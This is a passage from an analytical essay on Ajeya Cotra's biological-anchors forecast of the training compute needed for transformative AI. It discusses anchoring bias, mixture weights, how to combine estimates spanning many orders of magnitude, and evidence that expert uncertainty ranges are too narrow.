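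Her caution was sensible, but progress was faster than she assumed, so her starting figure would have been closer. Her growth assumptions imply that going from 1e23 to 1e35 effective FLOP takes 22 years. With her starting figure, it would take about 18.

### Estimates that depend on each other

Cotra left the evolution anchor unshifted partly in case she had undercounted evolution's computation. Moving it down by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below her long-horizon anchor, at 1e38 FLOP. This seemed "somewhat strange" to her, because the evolution anchor is meant for people who think our training methods will be less efficient than is usually assumed. She also expected some machine learning researchers to argue that even evolution's total was too low, and wanted the distribution to leave room for that view.

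The evolution anchor is above the long-horizon anchor partly because she thought it should be. The lowest saving that Shulman and Bostrom suggest, five orders of magnitude, would have put it at 1e36 and reversed the order. The neat progression of the six anchors, from a lifetime to the whole of evolution, is therefore weaker evidence that the method works than it may seem.

Cotra also used a starting point for the horizon lengths, taking the length of an animal generation (months or years) as the "naive" default for learning how to learn. She then listed ways to shorten this horizon and judged that they could plausibly cut it by two or three orders of magnitude, which leads to the medium-horizon anchor. Reaching the short-horizon anchor would require a reduction of five or six. Cotra gave the medium-horizon anchor 30 per cent of the weight, more than any other.

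She could have started with a short horizon, like that of the models of 2020, which learned from examples lasting about a second, and asked why it would need to be longer. A forecaster who accepted the first plausible answer might have settled on a few minutes. The success of later models on long tasks suggests that the short horizon would have been a better starting point.

Cotra set some of the anchor weights by subtraction. She first gave a 90 per cent chance that the compute implied by the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, and an 80 per cent chance that the compute implied by the long-horizon anchor, or less, would be. She then gave the four lowest anchors a total of 65 per cent, which left 15 per cent for the long-horizon anchor and 10 per cent for the evolution anchor. She might have chosen different weights if she had considered those two anchors separately.

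Cotra could see how someone might replace her 80 per cent with about a third. If they kept her 90 per cent, evolution's weight would rise from 10 per cent to about 57 per cent. If each anchor is represented only by its median, the overall median would then rise by more than six orders of magnitude, from 3e34 to 1e41 FLOP, while the upper bound, the level that covers 90 per cent, would stay at 1e41 FLOP.

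### Which way the error runs

Suppose a forecaster starts from a figure A and the true requirement is R. She moves in the right direction but covers only a fraction f of the distance, measured in OOMs. Her estimate X is then given by

log X = log A + f × (log R − log A),

and her error is

log X − log R = (1 − f) × (log A − log R).

If f is below 1, the estimate stays on the same side of the true value as its starting point, so an estimate that starts too low ends too low.

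For example, suppose that R is 1e33 and f is 0.6, which is roughly what the estate agents and the wheel of fortune would suggest. (Nobody knows what f is for FLOP estimates.)

| Starting figure | Estimate | Error | As an upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e24, a lifetime | about 3e29 | 3.6 OOMs too low | False |
| 1e41, evolution | about 2e36 | 3.2 OOMs too high | True, but loose |

The two estimates are about equally bad as predictions, but the second is far better for someone who wants to know how much compute would be enough. An upper bound is therefore more trustworthy when someone reaches it by starting high and moving down reluctantly than when they add a few orders of magnitude to a low figure.

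A figure can look high and still be too low. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. Their median answer was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order, starting with 1 × 2 × 3, gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Starting with the large numbers raised the estimates, but the students had only done the first few steps, and the product of those steps was still well below the answer. The estimate of 1e41 FLOP for evolution could also be too low, since higher inputs put the total for the brains alone at about 1e47.

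People who know about anchoring may also correct too much. If they start from a high figure, this can push the upper bound below the true requirement, whereas a bound that starts low and is raised too far is still valid. For example, someone who takes ten orders of magnitude off the evolution anchor to account for natural selection's inefficiency gets 1e31 FLOP, which is too low if the requirement is 1e33. Adjusting a bound downwards therefore needs better evidence than adjusting it upwards.

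An upper bound on the date needs a low estimate of growth, so Cotra's correction to the halving time made her forecast worse but did not undermine such a bound. Several of her other choices also raise the compute requirement or delay the date, including the extra order of magnitude for the model's size and the decision not to reduce the evolution anchor. These choices seem easier to justify in an upper bound than in a best guess.

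### Whether forecasts land where people expect them

A forecaster may also choose inputs to reach an answer that seems respectable. Yudkowsky makes this charge by citing a rule he attributes to the writer Charles Platt, that any AI forecast will put strong AI 30 years away. Scott Alexander's earlier review, *Biological Anchors*, gives Cotra's median date as 2052, 32 years after her report. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky quotes Yudkowsky's remark that he had wondered which "tunable underdetermined parameters" had let the model match the expected figure so exactly.

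The most famous forecasts fit the rule only loosely. Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years. But Moravec's 1988 forecast was for about 2010, only 22 years ahead.

*Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, uses a larger sample of public predictions originally collected by MIRI. The median prediction was 30 years ahead. The correlation between when a prediction was made and how many years ahead it was came to only 0.13, and predictions from before and after 2000 had very similar distances. If forecasters had been converging on a fixed date, the distance should have shrunk by about a year every year.

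All six predictions from before 1980 gave timelines shorter than 30 years, which would happen less than 2 per cent of the time if they came from the same distribution as the later ones. But Donald Michie's early survey of 63 researchers had a median of 50 years, longer than in most modern surveys. That median is hard to interpret because the survey apparently offered no options between 20 and 50 years.

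Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala thought the similarity between failed predictions and all predictions was a bad sign for recent ones. AI Impacts points out a selection bias in this argument. By 2010, a ten-year prediction made in 1990 had failed, but a thirty-year prediction made then was still open. Failed predictions therefore have shorter timelines than average, so if they still resemble the whole collection, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

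A constant distance can even be rational. Suppose that AI has a 2.3 per cent chance of arriving each year and that nobody learns anything except that it hasn't arrived yet. The median arrival date will always be 30 years away. The pattern still counts against the forecasts, since it suggests that people weren't learning much about when AI would arrive, but it is only weak evidence that they picked the date first.

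Karnofsky disputes how well the rule fits. He thought that a trend line through past forecasts would put Cotra's date more than 30 years out, and a simple regression supports this. But removing the forecasts for dates after 2100, an arbitrary cut, brings the line much closer to Platt's. Karnofsky also notes that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people he knows had read the same report and settled on 15 years or less. By 2022, even Cotra's own median had moved from 30 years away to about 18.

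His other reply is that "a few decades" was a good answer for the last few decades. In 2021, when his median estimate was about 2060, he considered Moravec's forecast impressive for 1988, when most people would have ignored the question. This reasoning is partly circular, because he judged the old forecasts by a date he had reached with the help of Cotra's report. The argument has become stronger, because the training runs and test results that now point to earlier dates don't depend on her anchors.

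Karnofsky also says that he and Cotra would probably have chosen a later date than Moravec in 1990, because both tend to adjust conservatively for a general "burden of proof". Such an adjustment depends on what people already find believable, so it pulls a forecast towards the accepted range. Platt's rule may therefore be partly right, though more for dates than for FLOP.

The rule is a weak objection to a compute estimate in any case. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth in Cotra's forecast, a requirement met in 20 years and one met in 40 differ by 11 OOMs (a factor of 100 billion), so forecasters could agree on "a few decades" and still disagree that much about the requirement.

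### Why repetition isn't confirmation

Cotra's report has become a starting point for other people's timelines. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, a 2022 forum post, asks people who got their date from someone else to say whose it is. In one of its sample answers, the speaker trusts Cotra because she seems to have thought about the question the most.

In an October 2022 survey, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people often discuss AI risk, named whom they relied on most, second-most and third-most for AI timelines. They most often named themselves and Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. Giving more points to first choices than to third choices made little difference to the results.

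The respondents volunteered, so they may not represent even the users of those websites, and people may like to say they think for themselves. The survey also didn't measure how much weight they gave each person. But it does show that many people who discussed these dates got them from a small number of sources.

The sources also overlap. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky calls Cotra's method the biggest influence on his timelines apart from trust in other people. Christiano and Dario Amodei were the two technical advisors whose discussions with Cotra led to the report. Christiano also supplied the comparison of human and natural technologies and the summary of algorithmic progress in six areas. Rough agreement among Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had never spoken.

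Estimates that take the figure of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain from Carlsmith through Cotra share any error in it, so their agreement doesn't show that the figure is accurate. If the brain performs 1e18 FLOP/s instead, they are all wrong, just as ten people reading the same faulty thermometer would all report the wrong temperature.

In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students factual questions about Switzerland and let them revise their answers several times. Students who saw other people's answers moved closer together and became more confident, but they did not become more accurate as a group. A narrowing range of AI forecasts could likewise result from forecasters seeing each other's estimates.

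People who copy a figure after checking it still deserve some weight. If someone works through Cotra's calculation and finds no mistake, that is some evidence that the arithmetic is right, but hardly any evidence about an input they didn't investigate.

### What reduces the effect

Trying harder reduces anchoring only in some situations. Epley and Gilovich (2005), in *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring*, found that payment for accuracy, or a warning about the bias, made people adjust further from starting points they had come up with themselves. Neither helped with numbers the experimenters had supplied. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson later found that payment can help with supplied numbers too, if people are sure which way to adjust. Forecasters can be fairly sure that a lifetime's 1e24 FLOP is too low for the methods of 2020. It is much less clear which way to adjust from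 evolution's 1e41, so extra effort may help less there.

Looking for reasons why a starting number is wrong seems to reduce its influence on the estimate. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, asked 60 German car experts to value a used car after mentioning a price of either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The valuations differed by about 1,000 marks between the two groups. When the researchers also asked for arguments against the price they had mentioned, the difference fell to about 350 marks. Hearing a number probably brings to mind facts that fit it, and asking for objections prompts people to consider other facts. For an upper bound, the useful objections are reasons the figure might be too low.

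A separate derivation can help if it uses different inputs. Ahuja and Schmidt estimated evolution's computation from energy rather than from the number of worms, and their best guesses were three to four orders of magnitude below Cotra's. But they already knew her figure, because their task was to revisit it. Richard Feynman described this danger in a 1974 speech about measurements of the electron's charge. Robert Millikan's early value was slightly too low. According to Feynman, later physicists approached the right value only gradually, over many years, because they looked harder for mistakes when their results were far from Millikan's. A better test would be to give the energy calculation to someone who didn't know Cotra's figure of 1e41.

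Forecasters can also start from both ends. Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, found that people who gave a low limit and a high limit in separate steps produced wider ranges than people who gave a range all at once, and that these ranges contained the truth more often. For TAI, one forecaster could start from 1e24 and move up while another starts from 1e41 and moves down, each going only as far as the evidence forces them to. If they stop at 1e29 and 1e36, the seven-OOM gap shows how much their estimates still depend on the starting point. The geometric mean of the two, about 3e32, would be a best guess, but a forecaster who wants a safe upper bound should keep 1e36.

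Writing down each adjustment lets other people undo it, though it probably doesn't make the person who chose it less biased. Cotra published her calculations in a notebook and spreadsheets that readers could change, and labelled the choices she had thought about least. With these, critics could replace her rate of algorithmic progress and keep the rest of the model.

Her last step, reading the dates as central estimates instead of late ones, is harder to undo. In a passage quoted in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, she admits to "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" in doing so. A reader who wants an upper bound on compute can skip this step because it did not change the FLOP figures.

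## Combining estimates that differ by many orders of magnitude

Getting a single upper bound means combining figures that range from 1e28 to 1e60 FLOP and don't all mean the same thing. The table lists the main ones. Its fourth column converts figures from after 2020 to the equivalent compute with 2020 algorithms, assuming that algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year.

| Estimate | FLOP | Algorithms of | In 2020 terms | Offered as |
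|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime anchor (Cotra) | 1e28 | 2020 | 1e28 | Centre |
| Short-horizon anchor (Cotra) | 1e31 | 2020 | 1e31 | Centre |
| Genome anchor (Cotra) | 3e33 | 2020 | 3e33 | Centre |
| Medium-horizon anchor (Cotra) | 3e34 | 2020 | 3e34 | Centre |
| Long-horizon anchor (Cotra) | 1e38 | 2020 | 1e38 | Centre |
| Evolution anchor (Cotra) | 1e41 | 2020 | 1e41 | Centre |
| Imitating a scientific paper (Barnett and Besiroglu), corrected constants | 2e29 | 2023 | 5e30 | Soft upper bound |
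| The same, Hoffmann's constants | 1e31 | 2023 | 3e32 | Soft upper bound |
| Full automation (Crox) | 2e32 | 2022 | 2e33 | Centre |
| Full automation (Davidson) | 1e36 | 2022 | 1e37 | Centre |
| TAI (Barnett's own view) | 1e32 | 2023 | 3e33 | Centre |
| TAI (Barnett's limit) | 1e40 | 2022 | 9e40 | "Hard upper bound" |
| Energy available to evolution (Erdil) | 1e45 | – | – | Ceiling |
| Every atom (Meandering Moose) | 1e60 | – | – | Objection to 1e41 |

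The base year matters little, since no conversion changes a figure by more than about 1.5 orders of magnitude. The last column matters more. Cotra's short-horizon anchor and the imitation estimate with Hoffmann's constants both come to 1e31 FLOP before conversion, but they are not estimates of the same quantity. Cotra thinks her figure has about a 50% chance of being too low if the anchor is right, while Barnett and Besiroglu offer theirs as an amount that would probably be enough.

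### Taking the highest figure

TAI needs only as much compute as the least demanding method that works. If every method in the table would work with the stated compute, the lowest figure would be a valid bound and the others would be unnecessary. If we know only that at least one would work, the safe choice is the highest figure, because the method it belongs to may be the only one that works.

Using the highest estimate as the upper bound is also unstable. A new estimate, however poor, can raise the bound but never lower it. In 2020, this rule would have given 1e41 for Cotra's anchors. Including a blog post about atoms raises the bound to 1e60, and including a search through every possible genome raises it to a number with 1.8 billion digits.

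The rule's result also depends on how many people have made estimates. Suppose that forecasters pick their figures at random from a bell curve centred on 1e32, with a standard deviation of three OOMs. The highest of ten figures will typically be around 4e36. The highest of a thousand will be around 5e41, even though the larger group knows no more about AI.

### Averaging

An ordinary average has much the same problem, because the largest number dominates it. The average of Cotra's six medians is about 1.7e40, almost exactly a sixth of the evolution anchor. Multiplying any of the four lowest medians by 1,000 would not visibly change this average. Adding the 1e60 figure would raise it to about 1.4e59.

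Averaging over a single distribution is no better. For the bell curve centred on 1e32 FLOP, the expected requirement is about 2e42 FLOP, even though the chance that TAI needs that much is only about 0.03 per cent. A few extremely high possibilities account for nearly all of the average.

Averaging the exponents instead gives the geometric mean, which is much steadier. It is about 2e34 for the six medians, and adding the 1e60 figure raises it to 1e38. The geometric mean is a sensible best guess, but three of the six medians are above 2e34, so a developer with that much compute would have roughly an even chance of success.

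### Cotra's weighted mixture

Cotra combines her anchors in a mixture distribution. She gives each anchor a weight and adds up the weighted distributions. The probability that a bound B is too low is then

P(R > B) = w₁P₁(R > B) + … + w₆P₆(R > B) + w₀P₀(R > B),

where w₁ to w₆ are the weights of the anchors, and w₀ is the weight of the possibility that TAI needs more compute than any of them predicts.

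| Anchor | Weight | Running total | Main reason for the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 5% | Models need far more examples than people do |
| Short horizon | 20% | 25% | Learning to predict what comes next may be most of the work |
| Genome | 10% | 35% | It may show how much of the training has to use long examples |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 65% | Various shortcuts could plausibly reduce years to hours or days |
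| Long horizon | 15% | 80% | A cautious default that assumes no shortcuts |
| Evolution | 10% | 90% | Allows for larger models or much less efficient training |
| None of these | 10% | 100% | All the anchors may be too low |

Epoch AI's summary gives the short-horizon anchor a weight of 15 per cent and the long-horizon anchor 20 per cent, while Cotra's text has these two weights the other way round. In both versions, the weights of the six anchors add up to 90 per cent.

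Cotra interprets the anchors broadly. For example, she counts the short-horizon anchor as right if researchers reach TAI with an amount of compute that fits its distribution, even if the training looks nothing like her sketch of it. The weights are therefore probabilities about amounts of compute, so an unfamiliar design that needs 1e31 FLOP doesn't belong in the last row, even if it has nothing to do with brains.

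Her full distributions have irregular shapes, but we can see roughly how the mixture behaves by treating each anchor as a bell curve around its median with a standard deviation of three OOMs. The mixture then has a median of about 1e35 FLOP, which agrees with Kokotajlo's reading of her results, and it reaches 80 per cent at about 2e40 FLOP. Counting only the medians would put the 80 per cent point at 1e38 FLOP, so the width of the individual estimates adds more than two OOMs to the bound.

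This method is much less sensitive to extremely high estimates than the other two. Including the 1e60 figure with a weight of 1 per cent raises the 80 per cent level from about 2e40 to 4e40. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the weights.

### The 10 per cent outside the anchors

The weight in the last row doesn't come from any anchor, so Cotra had to judge it separately. She gives several reasons for keeping it low. Models already recognise objects and control movement, abilities that natural selection strongly favoured, with far less computation than evolution used. Researchers could also avoid much of evolution's waste.

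Cotra's remaining reason is her doubt that even experts could justify being confident that a run of 1e41 FLOP would fail. Such a run would use almost twenty OOMs more compute than developers could reasonably afford in 2020. That is enough to train a model more than eight OOMs larger than the models of that time, on much more data than current trends suggest it would need. Most experts never think about runs of that size. An expert can be very pessimistic about machine learning at any realistic scale and still accept that 1e41 FLOP might be enough.

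This last argument works against someone who is nearly certain of failure. It helps less in choosing between 10 and 25 per cent, because it relies on experts who can rule out neither success nor failure. Cotra herself considers 25 per cent defensible, but not 50. The evidence from object recognition and motor control is stronger, but many animals have these abilities, and TAI presumably needs more.

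The table shows how the rough mixture changes when the weight on the last row varies and the six anchors split the remaining weight in the same proportions.

| Weight of "none of these" | Median (FLOP) | Probability that 1e41 is enough | Limit that the anchors can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1e35 | 82% | 90% |
| 25% | 3e36 | 68% | 75% |
| 50% | None | 46% | 50% |

Increasing the probability that all six anchors are too low from 10 to 25 per cent raises the median by only about 1.5 orders of magnitude, but the anchors can then no longer give an 80 per cent bound. Even Cotra's own weights, which give that case 10 per cent, can't provide a 95 per cent bound. Anyone who wants one would have to estimate how much compute TAI needs if all six anchors are too low, and put at least half of that 10 per cent below their bound.

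Cotra doesn't claim to know this. Her graph shows a seventh curve for the last row, but she calls it an arbitrary "dummy distribution" whose location is "completely irrelevant". She included it because the plotting software would otherwise scale up the other six to total 100 per cent. In calculating her dates, she assumes that TAI will not arrive this century if the requirement is above the evolution anchor.

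Later users of Cotra's model have tended to concentrate on the weights of individual anchors. Hobbhahn proposed three new sets of weights, which put the lifetime anchor as high as 16 per cent and the genome anchor as low as 1 per cent. In all three, the anchors still add up to 90 per cent. That may well be his considered view, but his version provides no separate check on this total, which limits how much confidence the model can give any upper bound.

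### Routes that fail together

A tempting way to get more confidence is to count the routes to TAI. Suppose there are five, like Kokotajlo's five projects, and each has a probability of one half of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all five fail is

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 per cent.

Five plans that are each no better than a coin toss would then give a 97 per cent bound at the cost of the most expensive one. But suppose there is also a 15 per cent chance of a shared obstacle that would block them all. The probability of total failure becomes

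0.15 + 0.85 × 1/32 ≈ 0.18.

The shared obstacle also raises each route's chance of failing from 50 to 57.5 per cent. Lowering the other risks so that each route still fails half the time makes little difference, since the chance that all fail is then 16 per cent. Finding more routes doesn't help much either. With ten routes, the chance that all fail is about 0.1 per cent if they are independent, but still about 15 per cent if they share the obstacle.

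Cotra largely avoids this problem because her anchors are competing answers to the same question. Adding an anchor reduces the weight on the others, but doesn't multiply the chance of failure by another factor below one. However, several of her anchors share inputs, so a mistake in one of them can shift much of the mixture in the same direction.

The brain estimate affects every anchor except evolution. If the brain performs 1e18 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, the lifetime and genome anchors rise by three OOMs and the three neural-network anchors rise by more than five, which puts the long-horizon anchor above the evolution anchor. In the rough mixture, with the same weights and widths, the probability that 1e41 FLOP isn't enough rises from 18 to 39 per cent. The bound therefore depends heavily on the brain estimate, although this calculation partly counts the same doubt twice, because some of the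 width of her distributions already covers uncertainty about the brain.

The neural-network and genome anchors also share the scaling exponent α. The genome anchor is less sensitive to α because its parameter count is close to that of existing models. Barnett and Besiroglu's method doesn't use the brain estimate, but it relies on extrapolated scaling laws, as Cotra's neural-network anchors do.

All of Cotra's anchors also assume that researchers have suitable data and training environments. If someone thinks there is a separate 15 per cent chance that these won't be available, the probability that one of the anchors works in practice falls from 90 per cent to about 77 per cent (0.90 × 0.85). More compute wouldn't necessarily help in the remaining cases.

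### How often expert ranges miss the truth

The weight of the last row is in effect a guess about how often a set of careful estimates misses the true value. People have checked how often this happens in fields where the true value, or at least a better measurement, later became available.

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined historical measurements and recommended values of fundamental constants and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. They counted how often a new result differed from the old one by more than 2.3 reported standard deviations, which should happen about 2 per cent of the time. They compare this to the overconfidence that psychologists find in the laboratory, where people give ranges that should contain the truth 98 per cent of the time, but the truth typically falls outside them in 20 to 45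 per cent of cases.

Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged on a wrong value, 17 kilometres per second below the one physicists accept today.

In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) used a much larger collection of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty. If the errors followed a bell curve, 4.6 per cent of pairs would differ by more than two standard uncertainties, and fewer than one in a million by more than five. For seven physical constants, 22 per cent of pairs differed by more than two, and 7.8 per cent by more than five.

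Some of these failures had causes that nobody could have included in an error bar beforehand. The operators of a particle collider near Geneva didn't know for the machine's first five years that electric trains were affecting their measurements. Current from the railway was leaking through the ground into the collider's vacuum pipe.

Bailey also found that physics results published close together in time agree better than those published further apart. Either expectations or shared methods must explain this. He thinks large disagreements would probably be even more common without the influence of expectations. Laboratories that tested identical samples without knowing the expected answer did no better, with 12 per cent of pairs differing by more than five standard uncertainties.

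Forecasts of new events are more like forecasts of AI. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* asked experts for ranges that should contain the outcome 75 per cent of the time. On average, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside the experts' ranges. Laypeople did worse, including those who were good with numbers.

For an upper bound, only outcomes above it count as misses. COVID-19 was more severe than most of these experts expected, but the 2014 Ebola outbreak was less severe than earlier experts expected, so experts don't reliably err in one direction. If misses are equally likely in both directions, an eighth of outcomes should fall above the top of a 75 per cent range. Since more than half of the outcomes fell outside the experts' ranges, more than a quarter would be above the top, at least twice the expected share.

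Doubling Cotra's 10 per cent in the same way gives 20 per cent, which is still below the 25 per cent she considers defensible. The comparison is loose, because a physicist who reports a constant to six digits has more room to be overconfident than someone whose estimates already span many orders of magnitude. But nearly all this evidence suggests that people's ranges are too narrow, so 25 per cent seems better than 10 for someone who wants a safe bound.

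### Other people's overall distributions

Davidson's estimate of 1e36 FLOP is for full automation. In his model, TAI takes one OOM less compute, or about 1e35 FLOP. This is close to Cotra's median, as one might expect, since his model extends hers. An aggressive version of his model has a median of 1e31 FLOP, so the median can move by five OOMs even within one framework.

The table's "hard upper bound" of 1e40 comes from Matthew Barnett's *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. He put his central estimate between 1e30 and 1e35. Both the bound and the estimate assume 2022 algorithms. To reach the estimate, he asked how long a text Chinchilla could reason about coherently. A reader who thinks it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post should conclude that human judges need at least 10 but fewer than 50 times as many tokens as an ideal judge. One can then extend the curve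 to the length of a scientific paper.

With Hoffmann's constants, the estimate for a typical paper is about 6e35 FLOP if judges need 10 times as many tokens as an ideal judge, so 1e40 leaves a margin of about four orders of magnitude. If they needed only about twice as many, the estimate would rise to 1e40. Barnett states no premises that would guarantee the limit, and in the same post he says that his method produces only a soft upper bound. He even thought it would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting. His 1e40 is best read as a soft bound that he considered very safe.

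Later in 2023, Barnett gave a full distribution, centred on about 1e32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of three OOMs. He set the centre a few OOMs below the result of his method because that result was an upper bound. A critic thought a central guess about four OOMs above GPT-4, or near 1e29 FLOP, was more reasonable. Barnett replied that, counting better algorithms as well as compute, his figure was only about 2.3 jumps the size of the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

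| Probability that this much is enough | Cotra, rough mixture (FLOP) | Barnett, in 2020 terms (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1e35 | 3e33 |
| 80% | 2e40 | 9e35 |
| 90% | Not reached | 2e37 |

The two centres are about 1.5 OOMs apart, but the 80 per cent levels differ by more than four, mostly because the distributions have different upper tails. Cotra gives separate weight to evolution and reserves 10 per cent for the possibility that even more compute is needed. Barnett uses a bell curve, which includes no separate probability that the whole method is wrong. If we reserve 10 per cent in his distribution too, its 80 per cent level rises by about one OOM, to 1e37, and it no longer has a 90 per cent level.

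The shape of the distribution also matters. Bailey found that large errors in measurements of physical constants are far more common than they would be under a normal distribution, and fit a curve with much heavier tails. Suppose we give Barnett's distribution similar tails (a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom), keeping his centre and using three OOMs as its scale. With 2023 algorithms, the probability that 1e40 FLOP isn't enough rises from about 0.4 per cent to 6 per cent. The 90 per cent bound rises by less than two OOMs, from 7e35 to 5e37. The 99 per cent bound rises from 1e39 to about 1e53, so nobody could defend a bound at that level without knowing the shape of the tail, and we have no evidence that far out.
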